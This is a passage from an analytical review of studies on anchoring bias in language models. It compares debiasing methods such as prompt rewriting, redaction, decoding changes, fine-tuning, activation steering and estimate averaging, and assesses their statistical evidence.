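An alternative is to remove the information and give the rest to a model that has never seen the original. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), a model first rewrites the prompt to leave out irrelevant parts that could harm the answer, then answers using only the rewritten prompt. An anchor left out of the rewritten prompt can affect the answer only through any influence it had on the rewriting.

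Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, tested a similar method, called self-help, as part of their BiasBuster framework. They asked models to rewrite a prompt so that it would not bias a reviewer. The method worked well when GPT-4 played an admissions officer and was asked either "would you admit" or "would you reject" a student. With the original prompts, GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students under the "admit" wording and 78.0% under the "reject" wording. After it rewrote the prompts, it admitted 27.0% and 28.0%. A general warning about cognitive bias did not narrow the gap.

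Self-help depends on how well the model rewrites the prompt. GPT-4 removed every mention of gender from a set of prompts about students' mathematical ability, while GPT-3.5 reduced the number of prompts that mentioned it by only 8.9%. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) criticises self-help for rewriting a prompt without first diagnosing the bias. In its own method, a model checks for bias, analyses it and then rewrites the prompt, repeating these steps if necessary. The paper reports better average accuracy across three biases, but anchoring is not one of them.

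In BiasBuster's anchoring test, the anchors are the model's own earlier decisions. The model considered students one at a time, with all its previous decisions in the conversation, and Echterhoff and colleagues repeated this with the students in different orders. They could not use prompt rewriting to remove the bias, because it came from the decisions and not from the wording. Instead, they showed the model the full list of students and decisions and asked it to change any decisions that might be biased. This is a form of reflection in which the model could still see the anchors.

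They scored the results by how far each student's admission rate across the different orders was from the overall admission rate. A higher average distance means the order mattered less. It rose from 0.250 to 0.283 for GPT-4, stayed at 0.362 for GPT-3.5 and fell from 0.200 to 0.120 for Llama 2 13B, which changed 52% of its decisions. The small rise for GPT-4 is weak evidence of an improvement, because the score also depends on how many students a model admits. A model that always admitted the same 30% of students would score 0.42 and one that always admitted the same half would score 0.5, though order would affect neither model.

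Christian and Mazor let a model choose whether to redact. They gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the copy's answer. The copy sees only that prompt, not the earlier conversation.

After an instruction to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in only 24%. The redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts it sent after this instruction. Qwen left them in 78% and stated the person's gender in 16%. Some prompts also left out the question.

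Christian and Mazor then supplied correct redactions themselves to see what the models would do with a properly blinded answer. Both models mostly accepted the copy's answer, and their own answers came closer to the blinded ones than with any instruction alone. This is good evidence that a blinded answer helps, but it does not show that the models can carry out the whole procedure unaided.

Even when the redaction was correct, the models sometimes overrode the copy's verdict. In the disputes, Qwen followed the verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%. GPT-4.1 accepted verdicts that favoured the user more often (83%) than those that did not (76%). A program could prevent overrides by using the copy's answer without returning it to the model that saw the original prompt.

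### Deciding what to withhold

A number is easiest to remove when it is in a known place. If a grading system stores earlier scores in their own field, a programmer can leave that field out of the prompt, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend doing so wherever the workflow allows. Related information may need to be removed too. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average grade of 5.00 with no added information and 4.80 when the prompt only described the text as a revision. Adding an attempt number and an earlier score lowered the grade to 4.36. Deleting the score but keeping the note about revision would probably have left part of the drop.

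In ordinary text, someone has to recognise that a number is irrelevant, and a model may not be good at this. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues tested whether QwQ could identify the type of bias in a prompt. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 1.00 for claims about what everyone else thinks and 0.91 for claims based on a recent news article. For a user's own opinion, it scored only 0.12, often treating the prompt as unbiased. Users' opinions also reduced the models' accuracy the most. A number that a user offers as a personal guess might be just as easy to miss.

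A filter that removes too much can also do harm. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's T-shirt experiment, the suggested price could distort the recommendation, but so could the production cost and the competitors' prices, which a sensible recommendation needs. For the invented quantities in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, removing the anchor would leave the model with no basis for an estimate.

The compliance data show that it can be hard to tell whether an anchor is useful. With the plain prompt and without seeing the old classifier's labels, GPT-4.1 classified 215 of the 441 examples correctly, compared with 219 for the old classifier. The old labels were therefore about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own and could have been useful evidence. The experiment could not measure that benefit because it showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that when human ratings are noisy,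 seeing an earlier score can help people calibrate their own.

A program can still use a number withheld from the model. It can collect the model's unanchored estimate and average it with the outside number, weighting each by its past accuracy. The weights, rather than the model, then determine how far the outside number moves the estimate. This also avoids showing the model the number in a follow-up message. In the T-shirt experiment, such a message often led Claude Haiku 4.5 to abandon its own price.

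## Rethinking prompts, altered decoding and fine-tuning on small open models

Sometimes a number has to stay in the prompt, either because the model needs it to answer or because nobody can tell in advance whether it is irrelevant. The remaining options are to prompt the model to reason differently about the question, change how it selects words, or retrain it. Huang and colleagues tried all three on two small open models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

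### The SynAnchors questions

Their dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 higher-or-lower questions and 40 questions with an unrelated number. People wrote a few examples, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated more in the same style, and people then looked up the answers and removed unsuitable questions. One higher-or-lower question asks how many billion cubic metres of water the world's avocado farms use each year. The true value is 6.9, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85. Another, which has no right answer, asks what the model would pay for a cinema ticket. One unrelated-number question asks how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter and includes the line "The number of notifications on your phone: 514".

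The researchers chose facts that models were unlikely to have memorised, so they asked about the tower's shrinkage rather than its height. This makes anchoring easier to detect but also raises the share of anchored questions, because an anchor has little effect on a fact the model already knows, as in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*.

For each question, Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers per condition and dropped the largest and smallest 15% before calculating the scores. They then counted the anchored questions using the significance test and their thresholds of 0.4 for the index and 0.2 for the relative error.

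### How the interventions work

Three of the interventions are short additions to the conversation. One asks the model to think carefully and cautiously before answering. Another supplies background knowledge that should help without giving away the answer. The third gives the model a second turn to reflect on its answer and improve it, with the anchor still in the conversation.

The researchers' own method, "Anti-DP" (Anti-Dual-Process), is named after the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. The researchers ask the model how it would assess the question with no reference value, and what objective standards exist apart from the information given. The model has up to 128 tokens to write down its criteria and rethink the question. In a final message, they ask for a more accurate answer based on those thoughts. Because Anti-DP combines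 step-by-step reasoning with a mild warning about the reference value, the experiment cannot show which of the two matters.

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, changes how the model chooses each token. A model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and a program can read off a prediction for the next token before the last layer. DoLa compares the two predictions:

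score = log(probability at the last layer) − log(probability at the early layer)

If the last layer gives "7" and "11" a probability of 0.3 each, but the early layer gave "7" only 0.05 and "11" 0.2, then the probability of "7" has grown sixfold and that of "11" by half, so "7" gets the higher score. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) says this kind of decoding favours tokens with more support in the higher layers. It was reasonable to try on anchoring because measurements inside Llama had found most of the anchor's influence in the first half of the layers. The researchers tested two versions, one taking the early prediction from a lower part of the stack and the other from a higher part.

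The last intervention is fine-tuning, or further training, on the model's own unbiased conversations. It uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In this experiment (rank 64), the addition to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, so LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Results by question type

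The table gives the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

| Intervention | Llama: higher-or-lower | Llama: unrelated number | Llama: all | Qwen: higher-or-lower | Qwen: unrelated number | Qwen: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Background knowledge | 43.3 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
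| Second turn | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| DoLa, higher layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Anti-DP | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

Anti-DP produced the largest improvement, ten percentage points for Llama, but it left Qwen's total almost unchanged. Fine-tuning was the only intervention that lowered both models' totals, by 1.4 points and 3 points.

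Qwen's total combines two changes in opposite directions. With Anti-DP, it was anchored on fewer higher-or-lower questions (20 of 58, down from 26 of 60) but more unrelated-number questions (20 of 40, up from 14 of 40). These counts are calculated from the percentages. Llama's count fell from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58 on the first type and rose from 11 of 38 to 13 of 39 on the second.

Huang and colleagues write that Anti-DP reduces anchoring except on Qwen's unrelated-number questions. On Llama's unrelated-number questions, the average relative error fell from 0.270 to 0.250, but two more questions were anchored. That increase is too small to show that Anti-DP harmed Llama. The evidence of harm is stronger for Qwen, whose average relative error rose from 0.233 to 0.315 along with its share of anchored questions.

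The wording of the prompt may explain the split. When a model has just said whether avocado farms use more or less than 10.85 billion cubic metres of water, a warning about a reference value clearly refers to that figure. A count of phone notifications is not a proposed answer, so the same warning could draw the model's attention to a number it would otherwise have ignored. A result from Kraishan counts somewhat against this guess, because it suggests that drawing attention to numbers does not always strengthen anchoring. When Kraishan told seven models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the average signed score fell by 0.015. The score fell on all five questions, but with so few questions the result was just short of significance (p = 0.057).

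The second turn increased anchoring most on Qwen's higher-or-lower questions, where the number of anchored questions rose from 26 to 33 and the average index from 0.463 to 0.557. Lou and Sun had found almost no change when they asked GPT-4 to reflect. Neither result suggests that a model will correct for an anchor just because it can answer again.

Background knowledge had the largest effect in the table, and it made anchoring worse. Llama was anchored on 23 of 37 unrelated-number questions, up from 11 of 38. This may be because background passages can contain numbers of their own. Also, if the unanchored answers came from a prompt without the background passage, any change the passage itself caused would count as anchoring.

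DoLa lowered the average index on higher-or-lower questions in both models, from 0.463 to 0.393 for Qwen in the better version. But it raised the average relative error on unrelated-number questions in both models. Within each model, DoLa's two versions have the same unrelated-number results, down to the third decimal of the relative error. That would be surprising for separate runs with random sampling, so the table may list one run twice.

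### Chance, missing questions and hidden direction

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The table contains 28 changes from the plain prompt, not counting the totals. Only two are significant at the 5% level in a rough test that treats each pair of runs as independent samples. These are Llama's improvement on higher-or-lower questions with Anti-DP (p of about 0.02) and its deterioration on unrelated-number questions with background knowledge (p of about 0.004). One or two such results among 28 would be expected by chance. A test that compared each pair of runs question by question could be more sensitive, but it would need the results for individual questions.

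The rows do not all cover the same questions, because the researchers excluded any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group and Llama often failed to give a usable number. Between 35 and 39 of Llama's 40 unrelated-number questions remained, depending on the intervention. These exclusions probably do not explain Llama's improvement with Anti-DP. Even if both of the excluded higher-or-lower questions had been anchored, the anchored share would have been 13 of 60, or 22%, still well below 38%.

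The fine-tuning results in the table dilute any benefit on the retested questions, because the researchers trained on some of the questions, retested the models only on the others, and then combined the new results with the old results for the training questions. The training set was also tiny, since the whole dataset has 100 questions, so the improvement of one to three points is weak evidence of what fine-tuning on thousands of examples would achieve.

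The researchers use the absolute value of the index, so the table could also hide an overcorrection, such as a change from 0.5 to −0.5.

The significance test does not fully guard against noise on the unrelated-number questions. With 100 pairs of answers, it can detect an average shift as small as a few percent, so a question with very variable answers can count as anchored even if the number barely moved the average. Anti-DP may be especially prone to this because the model writes new reasoning before each answer, which can lead to a different answer each time.

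### Training a model to ignore a cue

Later work on larger training sets has mostly dealt with cues other than numbers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's stated belief. The model's own response to the prompt without the cue becomes the training target for the prompt with it. One version trains the model's outputs to match, and another does the same for its activations, the internal values it computes while processing the text. Both reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by about the same amount.

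The same method would suit anchoring, with the model trained to give the same answer to the anchored prompt as it gives without the anchor. But it might also teach a model to ignore useful numbers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B with four versions of the method, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four versions reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. If the same is true of numbers, a model trained to disregard randomly drawn numbers would also give too little weight to an expert's forecast.

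The effect of the training also depended on where the hint appeared. Gupta and colleagues placed the hint before the answer options during training, and the training usually had a much smaller effect when they later placed the hint after the options. A model trained on anchors at the start of a prompt might therefore still follow an anchor in a later message, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with suggested T-shirt prices.

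### Steering a model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it is answering and leaves its weights alone. A separate team, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used it on two larger open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They gave each model pairs of prompts that were identical except for one piece of guidance. For the group of biases that includes anchoring, one prompt said that earlier examples and rules of thumb are usually reliable, and the other said that they are not. The average difference between the activations under the two prompts gives a direction v. While the model answers a new question, a program subtracts a multiple of that direction from its activations h:

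new h = h − α × v

The team tried 31 values of α at each of three layers, with 100 samples for each group of biases. At the best settings, the share of biased responses fell by 27.9% on average across the two models. That figure combines anchoring with base rate neglect, the sunk cost fallacy and status quo bias, so it does not show how much anchoring alone fell. Choosing the best of 93 settings also probably overstates the method's benefit.

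The control tests raise a more serious doubt, because random directions also reduced bias and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Directions learned from a different group of biases lowered the bias score by 0.13 from an unsteered score of 0.5, and the matching directions lowered it by 0.14. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's activations in any direction. The disturbance also lowered Qwen's scores on 25 tests of general ability by an average of 19.0 points, while Llama's fell by less than one point.

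A more precise intervention would require knowing which part of the model carries the anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to trace the effect to a sparse set of connections between components. Low and high anchors acted through much the same connections, so one intervention might work against both. The important connections differed between model families and changed with instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. An intervention built for one version of a model would therefore need retesting after any further training.

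## Showing opposing anchors and averaging several estimates

Fine-tuning and steering try to reduce an anchor's effect inside the model. Another approach tries to offset that effect, either by showing the model an opposing anchor or by averaging several estimates so that their errors cancel. Both ideas come from experiments on people.

### Listing reasons against the anchor

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested an approach called considering the opposite. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers. He told each expert that he thought it should sell for a certain price, either 2,800 or 5,000 Marks, asked whether that was too high or too low, and then asked what the car was worth. Before half of the experts gave their estimates, he also told them that a friend thought the price was too high (or too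 low) and asked them for arguments against it.

Experts who listed no arguments gave average estimates of 3,563 Marks after the high figure and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043. Among those who argued against the figure, the gap was only 347, so the anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The experts had more than five years in the trade and had the car in front of them.

Mussweiler and colleagues explain anchoring by what comes to mind. Someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 Marks may think of a Mercedes or a BMW, and still have those expensive cars in mind when making an estimate. Listing reasons against the anchor brings other facts to mind. But an expert who hears that a friend finds 5,000 Marks too high has also received a second hint about the value, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that hint from the effect of listing reasons.

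A second experiment makes it less clear that arguments weaken the anchor itself. Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the probability that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the probability that Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. The students first compared each probability with 20% or 80%, supposedly chosen at random. Some then listed three arguments for the event, some three against it, and the rest listed none. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations from the average for each question.

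| Arguments listed | After 80% | After 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| For the event | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Against the event | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

The arguments moved the estimates up or down, but the differences between the gaps were not significant. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event ended up below those who saw 20% and argued for it (−0.26 versus 0.12). With about ten students in each group, that reversal could be chance. Still, it illustrates how any method that offsets a bias instead of removing it can offset it by the wrong amount.

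None of the four strategies Lou and Sun compared asked a model why the hint might be too high or too low. Reflection comes closest, but a model can review its answer without questioning the hint.

### Averaging repeated guesses

In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Some people guessed again immediately and others three weeks later. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and also found that averaging the two guesses reduced error, with or without the delay. The table gives the mean squared errors from the original experiment.

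| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| After three weeks (173 people) | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The second guesses were worse than the first, but the average was better than either. The reason is in the formula for the squared error of an average:

error of average = (error of first + error of second + 2C) ÷ 4

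C is the average product of the two errors. It is large when people miss in the same direction both times, and zero when the errors are unrelated and have no overall bias. If C had been zero, the average in the first row would have had an error of about 298. Its actual error was 508, so C was about 420. After three weeks, C was about 318, so the guesses shared less error and averaging helped more.

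An anchor adds to C because it moves every guess in the same direction. Suppose an anchor raises all of a model's answers by 10 and random variation adds an error with a standard deviation of 6. The typical (root mean square) error of one answer is then 11.7. Averaging 30 answers only reduces it to 10.1, because averaging removes nearly all the random error but none of the 10 added by the anchor. This is why GPT-4's average index was still 0.88 after Lou and Sun averaged 30 runs of each prompt.

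Averaging therefore works better when something makes the second guess different from the first. Boing Boing (2009) describes an experiment in which people guessed the dates of historical events twice. Some simply guessed again, which helped little. Others were told to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate from that perspective. The average of their two guesses was significantly more accurate than their first guess, and the gain was about half of what they would have got from averaging with another person's guess.

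Other people's estimates may help reduce anchoring in particular. In *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias*, Isch and Centola (2026) found that sharing information in a network corrected the bias, while people working alone did not become less anchored.

### When two anchors cancel

With models, three different procedures can look like the same idea. Take a question about tomorrow's temperature with possible anchors of 60°F and 76°F:

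- In a joint prompt, the model sees both 60 and 76 and gives one answer.
- With separate prompts, one prompt contains 60 and another contains 76, and a program averages the two answers. The model never sees both numbers.
- In a multi-estimate answer, the prompt contains only one of the anchors, and the model gives several estimates in a single reply. A program then averages them.

The linear model shows what separate prompts can achieve. Let b be the baseline and w the weight on either anchor. The average of the answers after a high anchor H and a low anchor L is then:

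average = (1 − w) × b + w × (H + L) ÷ 2

Averaging leaves w unchanged. It has the same effect as replacing the two anchors with one at their midpoint, so the remaining bias is w times the distance from the baseline to that midpoint. If the midpoint equals the baseline, the bias disappears even when w is close to 1.

The two anchors may also have different weights, in which case the remaining bias is:

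bias = ½ × [weight of H × (H − b) − weight of L × (b − L)]

The effects of two anchors equally far above and below the baseline then cancel only if the anchors have equal weights. If the distances differ, the effects could cancel only by luck, because the weights would have to differ by exactly enough to offset the difference in distance.

A roughly chosen second anchor can still reduce bias. If the baseline is 68 and the first anchor is 76, the linear model with equal weights predicts a smaller bias with any second anchor between 44 and 76 than with the 76 alone. A second anchor on the opposite side of the baseline therefore reduces bias as long as it is less than three times as far from the baseline as the first.

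The right midpoint also depends on whether anchors shift a model's answers by similar amounts or by similar ratios. Jhang's anchors for a true value of 600 were 400 and 900. Their average is 650, which is 8% too high, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is exactly 600. The geometric mean of the two answers may be better for quantities such as populations or video views, where errors are often proportional.

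Placing two anchors evenly around the baseline requires knowing the baseline, and someone who can get that unanchored answer could just use it. Opposing anchors are therefore most useful when a number has to stay in the prompt and a person has a rough idea of the plausible range.

### GPT-4 with both hints

Lou and Sun tested the joint prompt with GPT-4 on the 12 questions that have "expert" hints. One question asked about the temperature in Ottawa, with hints of 60°F and 76°F. GPT-4's answers averaged 60.90 with the low hint and 75.73 with the high one, and the midpoint of these averages is 68.3. GPT-4 gave 68.53 with both hints in the prompt and 68.00 with neither.

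When GPT-4 saw one hint at a time, the high hint raised its answer by 7.73 degrees and the low hint lowered it by 7.10. The weights were 0.97 and 0.89, so it followed each hint almost completely. Averaging the two answers still nearly cancelled the shifts, leaving a bias of 0.3 degrees, which is half the difference between them.

The result was very different on question 6, which asked how many views a Little Big Town music video would have by the following week. Both hints, 384,700 and 534,700, were above GPT-4's baseline of 234,700. The separate answers average about 452,000, and the joint prompt gave 453,543. Both figures are almost double the baseline and close to the hints' midpoint of 459,700. The linear model fits with a weight of about 0.97.

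On both questions, the joint prompt gave nearly the same result as averaging the separate answers. The comparison is slightly uneven because the separate answers come from the chain-of-thought runs, but chain-of-thought had hardly changed GPT-4's index. Putting both hints in one prompt used one fewer call, without any clear gain or loss in accuracy.

The joint prompt brought GPT-4 close to its baseline on about eight of the 12 questions. It failed on the questions where both hints were on the same side of the baseline, as the linear model predicts.

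### How the questions favoured the method

Every prompt in this test contained the game's opening hint, and the baseline prompt left out only the extra "expert" hints. In the Ottawa question, the opening hint was 68°F, which is also the midpoint of 60 and 76. GPT-4's baseline answer of 68.00 copied the opening hint.

The next table compares the opening hint with the midpoint for all 12 questions.

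| Question | Opening hint | Extra hints | Midpoint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. People on stage at an Apple event | 10 | 8 and 12 | 10 | 9 |
| 6. Views of a Little Big Town video | 234,700 | 384,700 and 534,700 | 459,700 | 346,060 |
| 7. Temperature in Santa Rosa (°F) | 78 | 74 and 82 | 78 | 67 |
| 8. Temperature in Ottawa (°F) | 68 | 60 and 76 | 68 | 84 |
| 9. Views of a Sugarland video | 4,206,205 | 5,006,710 and 5,807,215 | 5,406,963 | 7,219,035 |
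| 10. American Express share price ($) | 100.73 | 99.23 and 102.23 | 100.73 | 97.14 |
| 11. Temperature in London (°C) | 16 | 20 and 24 | 22 | 23 |
| 12. Likes on a Sotheby's post | 3,078 | 2,228 and 3,928 | 3,078 | 3,110 |
| 13. Sotheby's share price ($) | 59.06 | 57.81 and 60.31 | 59.06 | 55.84 |
| 14. McDonald's share price ($) | 166.58 | 163.48 and 169.68 | 166.58 | 164.55 |
| 15. Roubles to the dollar | 62.3800 | 62.0985 and 62.6615 | 62.3800 | 63.4662 |
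| 16. Letter "a" in a Royal Ascot tweet | 6 | 10 and 14 | 12 | 5 |

In the eight questions where the midpoint of the two extra hints equals the opening hint, a model could return to its baseline by averaging the extra hints, averaging all three numbers, or ignoring the extra hints. The joint prompt's success on these questions is therefore weak evidence that it stops a model from anchoring.

These possibilities would produce different answers to Question 6. Repeating the opening hint would give 234,700, and averaging all three numbers would give 384,700. GPT-4's 453,543 is much closer to the average of the two extra hints. But this figure is an average over many runs, so GPT-4 may have averaged the two hints each time or chosen the higher one in some runs and the lower one in others.

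An answer can also return to the baseline and still be wrong, and when the anchors are informative, failing to return can be an improvement. The temperature in Ottawa was 84°F, so the high hint alone would have led to a better forecast than the balanced pair. On question 6, the baseline was about 111,000 views too low and the joint answer about 107,000 too high. For the other three questions with one-sided hints, the midpoint is closer to the outcome than the opening hint is on questions 9 and 11, but further away on question 16.

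The game's other questions better show how well real pairs of numbers balance. Among the 42 with factual hints, the midpoint of the two hints equals the opening hint in only four. In the median question, the midpoint differs from the opening hint by about 11% of the gap between the two hints. If a model's baseline repeats the opening hint and the linear model holds, the average bias would be about a fifth as large with both hints as with one.

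Some of the factual pairs would do much worse. One question is how many words a tweet by the City of Vancouver will contain. The opening hint is 47 words, and the extra hints are the lengths of the shortest and longest tweets of the past two days, 3 and 45 words. Their midpoint of 24 would pull the answer far below the baseline, though the tweet had 29 words.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef's T-shirt experiment gives a rough check of separate prompts with a newer model, GPT-5.4 Mini. When the suggestion was in the original prompt, $10 lowered the average recommendation by $5.26. The index of 0.12 between $10 and $160 implies that $160 raised it by about $13. Averaging the two sets of recommendations would give a price about $4 above the model's usual $58, a smaller error than with either suggestion alone. The two effects don't fully cancel because $160 is much further from $58 than $10 is.

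### Five weighted estimates in one answer

In the autumn of 2026, Jhang tested multi-estimate answers on several biases, including anchoring. In the direct format, a model gave one number. In the multi-estimate format, it gave five estimates, each with a weight for its likelihood, and a program calculated the weighted average.

In an example from another part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated how likely it was that a man who loves hiking and birdwatching both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% in the direct format. In the other format it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the direct answer.

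The anchoring experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones. In each of the two formats, Jhang asked every question with no anchor, with a high anchor and with a low anchor. Each prompt contained at most one anchor, so the procedure did not balance a high number against a low one.

With anchors labelled as random, the average index of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.946 in the direct format to 0.338 in the multi-estimate format, while that of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.039 to 0.197. These are log indices, so they can be converted into ratios. Qwen's typical answer after the high anchor was 2.15 times its answer after the low anchor in the direct format and 1.32 times in the multi-estimate format. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap between the two answers grew from 3% to 17%.

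The opposite results may reflect how the two models normally answer. One usually repeats the anchor, while the other usually gives a memorized answer. When asked for five estimates, both have to produce other numbers. These could dilute the anchor in the first model's estimates, but the second model could draw on the anchor to produce them. This explanation is a guess that the experiment did not test.

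Neither change comes from a confirmatory test. Jhang preregistered which comparisons would be confirmatory for each model, and Qwen3-8B had none. For gpt-oss-120b, the only confirmatory anchoring test was whether random anchors affected its direct answers, and it found no significant effect. Jhang ran a confirmatory test of whether the multi-estimate format changed the effect of random anchors only for Claude Sonnet 5.5. That test found no significant change, which does not rule out a small one.

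The newest models showed little anchoring to reduce. Claude Sonnet 5.5, like GPT-6.1 Sol, had a small average index in the direct format. Screening for known answers excluded GPT-6.1 Sol from the formal anchoring tests, along with Gemini 3.8 Flash at both low and high thinking settings. Jhang had set 0.10 as the smallest change in the index that mattered, but an index as small as gpt-oss-120b's 0.039 cannot fall by that much without turning negative.

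A model can have a small index without knowing the answer. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* that Llama and Qwen models resisted anchors when confident, whether right or wrong. Harder questions would therefore give averaging methods more anchoring to reduce only if the models were also unsure of their answers.

Jhang also tried changing the response scale. In a small pilot with four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini gave five estimates for problems that contained irrelevant high or low anchors. The gap between its answers was 3.27 percentage points on a scale of 0 to 100 and 0.87 points, after conversion, on a scale of 0 to 13. In a larger preregistered test of the scales, on probability problems without the added anchors, the 0 to 13 scale increased the average error by about 7 to 8 points. The unusual scale may therefore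 make the answers worse overall, even if it weakens anchoring.

The five estimates are not independent, which is the biggest difference from averaging people's guesses. A model generates each token based on all the text before it, so the fifth estimate depends on the prompt's anchor and the first four estimates. The three-week delay in Vul and Pashler's experiment made people's guesses more independent, but a single reply has no equivalent delay.

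A follow-up experiment on four models, including Qwen3-8B, separated the effect of asking for five estimates from the effect of averaging them. It did not test anchoring. In one set of problems, the models had to update a probability given new evidence. In another, they had to estimate the overall chance of success from the success or failure rates of two groups. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

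| Response format | Updating a probability | Combining two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One estimate after written arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for five estimates made the models worse at updating probabilities and better at combining groups, but written arithmetic beat it on both tasks. Most of these differences come from the request itself rather than from averaging the answers. For the updating problems, Jhang calculated the error from the same weighted replies in three ways. It was 10.51 points for the weighted average, 10.56 for a plain average and 10.63 for the top estimate alone, so averaging removed only about a tenth of a point.

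## Reasoning models compared with ordinary models

Reasoning models write out their working without being asked. Similar written working helped in Jhang's follow-up experiment, so reasoning models might anchor less than ordinary ones. Several studies have tested this by giving both kinds of model the same anchored questions. This comparison is limited because the models differ in much more than whether they reason.

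### Eleven models on the same questions

Huang and colleagues tried interventions on two small models and also ran the plain SynAnchors questions on eleven models. Nine were ordinary models, ranging from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to GPT-4o. The other two were reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode.

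The table gives the number of questions on which each model was anchored, calculated from the published percentages. The totals vary because Huang and colleagues dropped any question with too few usable answers.

| Model | Higher-or-lower | Unrelated number | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 of 2 | 22 of 36 | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 of 44 | 27 of 40 | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 34 of 54 | 13 of 38 | 51.1% |
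| Phi-3.5-mini | 17 of 29 | 14 of 38 | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 10 of 26 | 18 of 40 | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 60 | 14 of 40 | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 of 60 | 11 of 38 | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22 of 60 | 5 of 39 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 20 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 22.0% |

The two reasoning models have the lowest totals, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning helps. But these totals are only slightly lower than GPT-4o's, by 2.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.3 for Qwen3-235B. The differences between some ordinary models are larger. The total falls by 9.7 points from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, and by 22.4 from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B.

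The gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o was anchored on 27 of about 100 questions, and the two reasoning models on 25 and 22. Even for Qwen3-235B, which had the larger gap, a rough test that treats the runs as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.4.

The figure at the top of the table, Qwen2.5-0.5B's 60.5%, comes almost entirely from the unrelated-number questions, because the model gave enough usable answers on only two of the 60 higher-or-lower questions. Llama-3.2-1B's 57.1% is a better guide to how small models behave.

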